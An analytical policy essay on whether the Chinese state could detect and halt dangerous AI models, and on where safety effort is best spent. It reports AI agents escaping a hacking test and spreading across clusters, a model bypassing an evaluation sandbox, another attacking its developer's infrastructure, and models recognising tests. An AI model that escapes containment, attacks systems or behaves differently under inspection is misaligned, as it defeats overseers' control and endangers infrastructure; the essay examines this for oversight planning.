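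These talks may have had little to do with catastrophe. The same officials discussed the theft of Chinese technology and the funding of start-ups, and they worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. Whatever its purpose, a ban on exporting model weights would keep them from foreign attackers. But a rule meant to protect valuable technology could miss a model that was commercially ordinary but unusually good at helping attackers.

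Beijing had not imposed such limits by the summer. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) states that Chinese lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, but suggests that support for open weights might be less durable than those leaders believed. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might eventually judge its best models too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

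### Who would notice the danger?

Before an order can prevent harm, someone has to notice the danger, officials have to understand it, and leaders have to decide in time. The order then has to work. If each chance below assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, then:

chance of prevention = chance of noticing × chance of understanding × chance of deciding in time × chance that the order works

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose these chances are 30%, 60%, 90% and 90%. The state would then prevent the harm about 15% of the time. Making a timely decision certain would raise that only to 16%, whereas raising the first two chances to 80% each would raise it to 52%. A government's power to give orders therefore helps little if it doesn't know when to use that power.

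China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). If their developers don't test them for dangerous capabilities, outside testers have to find the problems. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. However, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA did not test frontier models itself, and mainly represented China abroad and advised the government.

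Some of its members do test models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which ran the DeepSight comparison, has also built a hacking test with several linked machines and real defences. None of the seven models it tested in 2025 got past defences such as web application firewalls. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state institute that now invites developers to register for safety evaluations, tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai that year. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

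These bodies can find dangerous abilities, but CAICT was testing models that anyone could already download. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of members' evaluations is sometimes unclear. China also has no equivalent of the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic has advocated, although its standards let developers commission outside assessments (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). In August, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed its testing sandbox. Foreign testers can provide a second check on published models, but they can't observe training inside Chinese companies.

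The state would therefore depend on companies to report their own failures. They have some reason to do so, since in 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software. MiniMax did disclose that its M4 model had attacked the company's own infrastructure, but not until it launched the model in December 2026.

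Companies and local officials also have reasons to stay quiet. A company that reports a dangerous model may lose its launch date, and a local official who passes the report on may have to explain why nobody acted sooner. After the SARS epidemic, China built a national system for reporting outbreaks directly. Yet in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. The government locked down the city 20 days later. Few other states could have carried out such a drastic step so fast, but China had already lost the early weeks of the outbreak.

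Secrecy about AI could create a similar problem. Participants in the Commerce Ministry's meetings discussed treating any leak of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence. Depending on its wording, such a law could deter engineers from showing outside experts the records of a model's behaviour.

### Would officials understand it and act?

Officials would probably recognise an AI-assisted attack on a power grid faster than a model that behaves well under inspection and differently elsewhere, because the attack resembles threats that Chinese security agencies already handle. In late 2025 CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also said that Chinese safety tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more weight on frontier risks.

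Political concerns could also affect how officials interpret a warning. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. State security minister Chen Yixin warned in September that AI could endanger the Communist Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026). Chen also named Mythos and an OpenAI model as threats to Chinese infrastructure. An official with these priorities might first treat strange behaviour by a Chinese AI agent as a foreign intrusion.

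That may be changing. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, but now take it more seriously. The *Qiushi* essay supports this reading.

Once senior leaders were convinced, they could act within hours. Convincing them would be harder if the evidence were ambiguous and the company important. Open models have brought Chinese developers users, investment and goodwill abroad, and Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. A stop order would also set China back more if American companies kept going. Several agencies have a stake in AI, including the CAC and the ministries responsible for commerce, industry and state security, so the first agency to hear of a problem might not be able to stop it.

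Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or use of specific high-risk AI. The government could surely halt a project without such a law, so the law would mainly be useful for establishing who decides and on what evidence.

### If the dangerous system is still inside a company

Suppose a Chinese company's agents escape from a hacking test, as OpenAI's did, and take over part of the company's computing cluster. The company takes ten days to notice, about as long as OpenAI took. Officials need two more days to understand the problem and three to decide and act, so the response takes 15 days. If Beijing could decide and act in an hour, the response would still take 12 days. If the company read its agents' records and noticed within a day, the response would take six days, even with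 the slower government. A day may still be too long, because OpenAI's agents spread to several clusters in less than that.

After that, the state's powers would help a lot. Officials could cut the data centre's power and network connections, freeze the company's accounts with other cloud providers and forbid staff to restart the system. This would probably work if the agents had not copied themselves elsewhere. The company's engineers would still have to work out which machines the agents had reached and which passwords they had stolen, and poor records would slow that work no matter who did it.

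The state would find it harder to catch a problem that arose during training. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If such a model developed aims its trainers did not intend, no customer would be using it yet and no registration rule would apply. An inspector who arrived after training could test the finished model, but these models increasingly recognise tests, so the inspector might miss those aims.

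The state could take over the laboratory, but that might not end the risk. A system able to break into foreign networks would be valuable to the military and the intelligence services, so the government might keep running it.

### If the model is already public

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and three weeks later a foreign institute shows that an altered copy reliably helps people make a dangerous virus. The same day, Beijing orders the company to withdraw the model. The company closes its own service, and Chinese websites delete the files.

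By then the weights are also on American and European servers and on private computers. Chinese law does not bind the people who run these machines, and many people who have copies cannot be identified. If there are 10,000 copies and the order, with help from foreign governments, removes 99% of them, the remaining 100 still work and can be copied again.

Even a partial withdrawal would reduce some kinds of misuse. For example, an order from Beijing could have cut off whoever attacked the Korean financial firms, at least temporarily, if they were using a reseller that relied on DeepSeek's own servers. A withdrawal would do little to stop a group trying to cause a pandemic, because the group would need only one working copy of the model.

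Beijing could still help by blocking the next version, ordering the company to share its test results and training-data details with foreign defenders, and helping other governments find hosts. The speed of the response would depend on arrangements made beforehand. 青原 describes cases in 2026 in which one flaw in a widely used open model harmed companies in dozens of countries, while incompatible reporting rules delayed the response. Thorbecke recommends direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information.

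The state can intervene with full effect only before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights up to 11 days after opening the service. An order to withhold them could have kept every copy under the company's control, but officials would have needed test results before then, and the British and American assessment covered only cyber capabilities.

### Could Washington do better?

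The American government can also act abruptly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards.

American companies can challenge such orders in court more easily than Chinese ones can, which might delay action in a crisis. Washington has an advantage in the earlier steps, because the leading American developers test and publish more, and CAISI can test models itself. The order to Anthropic worked worldwide because the models were closed. Neither government could recall open models that had already been published, such as OpenAI's 2025 open models or GLM-5.3.

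### Which company functions can the state take over?

| Function | Could the Chinese state do it instead? |
|---|---|
| Pausing training or closing a service | Yes, within China |
| Deciding whether to publish weights | Yes, if it has test results before the release |
| Testing a finished model | Partly, with early access and many more testers |
| Keeping dangerous material out of training data | It can require this, but the company has to do it |
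| Watching agents during training | Only with its own staff or monitoring inside the company |
| Containing an escaped agent in the first hours | Very unlikely |
| Recalling published weights | No, and neither can the company |

The state is best suited to tasks that require authority, and least suited to those that require detailed knowledge of a particular model still in development. It could gain some of that knowledge by placing inspectors in the main laboratories, but they would need the logs, tests and skilled staff that a careful company would have anyway.

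Requiring companies to report failed tests and near misses would probably help more than giving the state a new power to suspend development. Beijing can already stop almost any Chinese company, but it has no reliable way of learning which one needs to be stopped. Companies would be more likely to report problems if they weren't punished for doing so honestly.

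## How high a priority is better safety practice in China?

Better safety practice in China is a high priority for anyone who expects open models to cause much of the catastrophic risk. It is a lower priority, though not a trivial one, for anyone who thinks the risk comes mostly from the leading developer's own systems. Either way, the same money, staff and political effort might reduce risk more if used for something else.

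Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, often compare such choices by scale, tractability and neglect. Scale is how much harm a full solution would prevent, tractability is how much progress extra effort buys, and neglect is how little effort already goes into the problem. In one common version, the three multiply together:

risk removed per extra person = (risk removed ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in staff) × (% increase in staff ÷ extra person)

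As a made-up example, suppose 50 people worked on frontier safety in China and 5,000 worked on it at American companies. One more person would add 2% to the Chinese effort and 0.02% to the American one. If both problems were equally tractable, the American problem would have to be 100 times as large for the extra person to do as much good there. But the Chinese problem may be less tractable, since a field can be small because progress in it is hard.

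The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Approach | Main risks it could reduce | Tractability | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading Chinese developers to test models and publish frameworks | Misuse and accidents with open models | Moderate | High |
| Improving practice at American leaders | Loss of control, accidents before release | Moderate | Low |
| Export controls and action against distillation | Early spread of dangerous abilities, a Chinese lead | Moderate for chips, low for distillation | Low |
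| Competitive American open models | Accidents with agents in businesses | Moderate, but expensive | Low |
| Patching and DNA-synthesis screening | Misuse of any model | High for some software, lower elsewhere | Moderate |
| US-China agreement | Race pressure, slow responses to incidents | Low for binding limits, higher for alerts | Moderate |

### Persuading Chinese developers

In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), James Zhang and colleagues propose a way to make Chinese companies adopt safety frameworks. They argue that these frameworks would serve goals China's leaders have already set, and that regulators already have the means to require them.

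In 2025, Xi Jinping called for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In Chinese law, emergency response includes prevention and preparation. China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and the national AI safety framework mentions AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that copy themselves. Developers' safety frameworks are an existing tool for managing such risks. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish them, and the European Union's code of practice asks for them too. Chinese regulators already make companies test their models against a list of 31 content risks, so they could presumably enforce a requirement to test for a few catastrophic ones.

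That last step is weaker than it looks, because judging whether a model helps with a pathogen takes specialists, whereas an inspector can recognise a banned political statement by reading it. Remler (2026) also objects, in *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, that China's AI rules are an instrument of political control and not about safety in the Western sense. If that is right, a framework could become a paperwork exercise, though it would still give officials test results they now lack.

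A safety mandate does not look imminent. The legal scholar Zhou Hui, who wants a comprehensive AI law, concedes that Chinese legal experts disagree about whether China needs one, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also describes it as surprising that a long safety report from CAICT, the state institute that evaluates models, did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks.

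In late 2026, companies changed their safety practices faster than the law changed. DeepSeek wrote a policy that borrows its red lines from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, though the policy disappeared from its website within a day. Tencent had outsiders test a model before release, and MiniMax held back its weights. These changes are the best evidence that persuasion can work, because Chinese safety groups were directly involved in at least two of them. But the companies had also just built models that could attack real systems, which may have alarmed them more than any argument did.

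The main objection to prioritizing better safety practice is that a company can adopt a safety framework and still publish weights that anyone can make dangerous. Persuading companies would therefore achieve little if it only made their models better at refusing harmful requests.

### Improving practice at the American leaders

People who think the most capable developer determines most of the risk usually want to improve safety practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first. These companies can change quickly, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. American legislators, courts, journalists and employees can also pressure them directly but have little influence on DeepSeek.

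The main objection is that even the best current safety methods may be inadequate for the systems that matter most. Competition among American companies also limits how long any of them will wait.

Remler argues that the most rigorous research and most consequential regulation have focused almost entirely on American developers and given Chinese ones "a free pass". By June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. This is good evidence that Chinese models received too little scrutiny. American models may not have received enough either, since no company had earned more than a D+ for existential safety.

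### Export controls and distillation

Supporters of export controls want to deny China advanced chips and the tools for making them. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended wider controls and better enforcement in an earlier report on DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

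China's much smaller share of the world's computing power is consistent with export controls working. But the committee reported that DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. Z.ai also built GLM-5.3 while on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. In testimony to the committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The lag in 2026 was not clearly longer, and nobody can observe what it would have been without controls.

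A longer lag would give defenders more time and make a Chinese lead less likely. It would not make the models that Chinese companies release safer, and a company short of chips might use fewer of them for testing.

Distillation is harder to control than chips. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites Anthropic's finding that large Chinese developers had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. To block distillation, a company therefore has to check identities or find patterns across many accounts, because cutting off its heaviest users is not enough.

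The House committees want to penalize such extraction, but they also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Punishing Chinese companies would not stop that supply, or stop developers from improving their models' hacking skills through practice, as Z.ai did.

### American open models and the House committees' proposals

Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

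The House committees' joint investigation asked whether American strategy forces companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees concluded that the United States lacks an open model that can compete on price and performance. Their report groups its recommendations under five headings:

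- Build an American alternative.
- Know what is running.
- Share threat information and strengthen defences.
- Impose costs on illicit extraction.
- Set durable rules and work with allies.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations under five headings. They include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also include an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, which looks especially useful for its cost because a company cannot replace a faulty model it does not know it has. None of the headings concerns persuading Chinese developers to test their models.

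American open models could make ordinary business agents safer if their developers tested them better, as OpenAI did with its open models in 2025. The models would also have to be cheap. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities would always ignore security for a lower upfront cost.

The objection is that a competitive American open model would do little to reduce misuse. Attackers would keep their copies of Chinese models and gain another capable model to download. If the American model were more capable than the Chinese ones, releasing it would let attackers do more and raise the standard DeepSeek uses to decide what to publish.

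### Defences that work whoever built the model

Patching software and screening DNA orders reduce misuse whether the attacker has a Chinese model, an American one or none. Better maintenance would probably have stopped many of the recorded AI-assisted break-ins, though fixing some equipment can take years.

In DNA screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many biosecurity researchers want governments to make this compulsory. Voluntary screening has large gaps. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Even if 90% of companies screened perfectly, an attacker could look for one of the other 10%. China has a large DNA-synthesis industry, so Chinese screening rules would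 matter even if Chinese AI developers changed nothing.

Faster testing by outsiders would also help. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, whereas CAISI took three weeks with GLM-5.2. A quick assessment would warn companies and cloud providers, but the weights would usually already be public unless the developer had delayed releasing them.

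None of these defences does much about a company losing control of its own most capable system.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in May 2026, the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue with no start date. The United States had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. When Xi visited Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set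 up a new AI safety channel*).

The September agreement left out much of what would make the incident channel useful. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

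Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That exchange is the part of the talks most likely to affect Chinese companies directly. But after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent emphasised an agreement on weapons. According to AsiaOne, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

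Supporters of such agreements can point to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A channel could matter a great deal if a Chinese AI agent attacked American infrastructure by accident, because the American government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But a channel only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

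An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, proposed a more ambitious plan. According to AI Safety in China, it included shared testing tools and international protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. But official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. The American side is also wary of binding commitments. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

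### Do export controls make cooperation on safety harder?

US chip controls have not prevented talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi still reached an agreement on military AI three days later. Both governments evidently thought reducing the chance of an accidental war was in their interest, whatever they thought of each other's trade policy.

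New controls could still upset a broader deal. Sinolytics' *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* says Beijing believes the proposed MATCH Act, which would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to follow, could trigger renewed escalation. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials have held some of the AI discussions during trade consultations, so a trade dispute could disrupt those discussions too.

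Chip controls probably do the most damage to cooperation that requires trust. An alert about an escaped agent gives away little information, but to verify a joint slowdown, each side would have to let the other learn where its chips are and what they are being used for. China may refuse if it expects Washington to use that information to enforce the controls. The American government could also offer to relax the controls in return for safety commitments, though nothing in the September announcement suggests that it has.

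The effect on companies is also uncertain. A Chinese developer under American sanctions may be less willing to share test results with CAISI, but it still has its own reasons to avoid accidents and can work with Chinese testers. The best argument for separating the two issues is that Chinese safety practice can improve without an agreement between governments.

### A calculation with invented numbers

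All the numbers in this example are invented. Reader A thinks the leading developer's own systems account for most AI risk, while Reader B is more worried about open models.

| Source of catastrophic risk | Reader A | Reader B | Part that better Chinese practice removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's own systems | 85% | 40% | None if the leader is American |
| Misuse of open weights | 5% | 30% | One-fifth |
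| Open-weight agents | 5% | 15% | One-fifth |
| Race effects | 5% | 15% | One-tenth |

Better Chinese practice cuts total risk by 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5% for Reader A and by 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 10.5% for Reader B.

Now suppose that better Chinese practice would also remove a fifth of the risk from the leader's systems if the leader were Chinese. If *p* is the chance of a Chinese leader, the reduction becomes:

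reduction = 0.2 × (misuse + agents) + 0.1 × race effects + 0.2 × *p* × leader's systems

If *p* is 50%, the last term adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 85 = 8.5 points for Reader A, raising the total from 2.5% to 11%. For Reader B, it adds 4 points, raising the total to 14.5%. So the people most convinced that the leader determines the risk have the most reason to care who will lead.

The same assumptions allow a comparison with better safety practice at American companies. Suppose better American practice would remove a fifth of the risk from the leader's systems if the leader were American, and would remove no other risk.

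| Chance of a Chinese leader | Reader A: better Chinese practice | Reader A: better American practice | Reader B: better Chinese practice | Reader B: better American practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 17% | 10.5% | 8% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 15.3% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 11% | 8.5% | 14.5% | 4% |

Reader A would put American practice first unless the chance that a Chinese developer leads exceeded about 43%. Reader B would put Chinese practice first whatever that chance, if both kinds of improvement were equally easy to achieve, but they probably are not. If the chance were 10%, Reader B should prefer to work on American practice if the same effort were less than about 64% as likely to succeed in China.

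### Which inputs drive the answer?

Reader A's figure depends mostly on the chance that a Chinese developer will lead. Every 10 percentage points of that chance add 1.7 points to the reduction, and when the chance is above about 15%, it accounts for more than half of the total. We can estimate the chance fairly well for the next year or two, when China's shortage of computing power makes a general lead unlikely. A 50% chance would make sense only over a much longer period, for which current measurements of China's lag are of little use.

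Reader B's figure depends mostly on how much of the open-weight risk better practice removes. Assuming no chance that a Chinese developer takes the lead, the reduction is 10.5% if better practice removes a fifth of that risk, as Reader B assumes, 3.75% if it removes a twentieth, and 24% if it removes half. A twentieth is plausible if developers only improve refusals. A fifth probably requires several companies to withhold dangerous weights, because restraint by one company does little to lower the chance that someone publishes them.

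Race effects matter much less in this example. Even if better safety practice in China removed 30% of them, the reduction would grow by only 1 point for Reader A and 3 points for Reader B.

There is least evidence on how to divide the risk between the leader's systems and everything else. Reader A's 85% depends on AI capabilities rising rapidly, and Reader B's 30% for misuse depends partly on how much future models will help people who want to cause a pandemic. Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would help with Reader A's figure, and laboratory trials with trained biologists would help with Reader B's. More jailbreak tests of Chinese models would not settle either figure.

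Until we have such evidence, it seems unwise to plan as if either reader were certainly right. If each were equally likely to be right and the chance of a Chinese leader were 10%, better Chinese practice would cut risk by about 7.8% on average and better American practice by about 11.3%. That would justify putting more effort into American companies, but not more than ten times as much, and because Chinese practice is neglected, there is a stronger case for the next person or dollar to go there. The choice also depends on who is making it. A safety researcher in Beijing may be able to influence DeepSeek's next release but has almost no way to change how OpenAI trains its models, so it could make sense for them to work on Chinese practice even if they share Reader A's beliefs.
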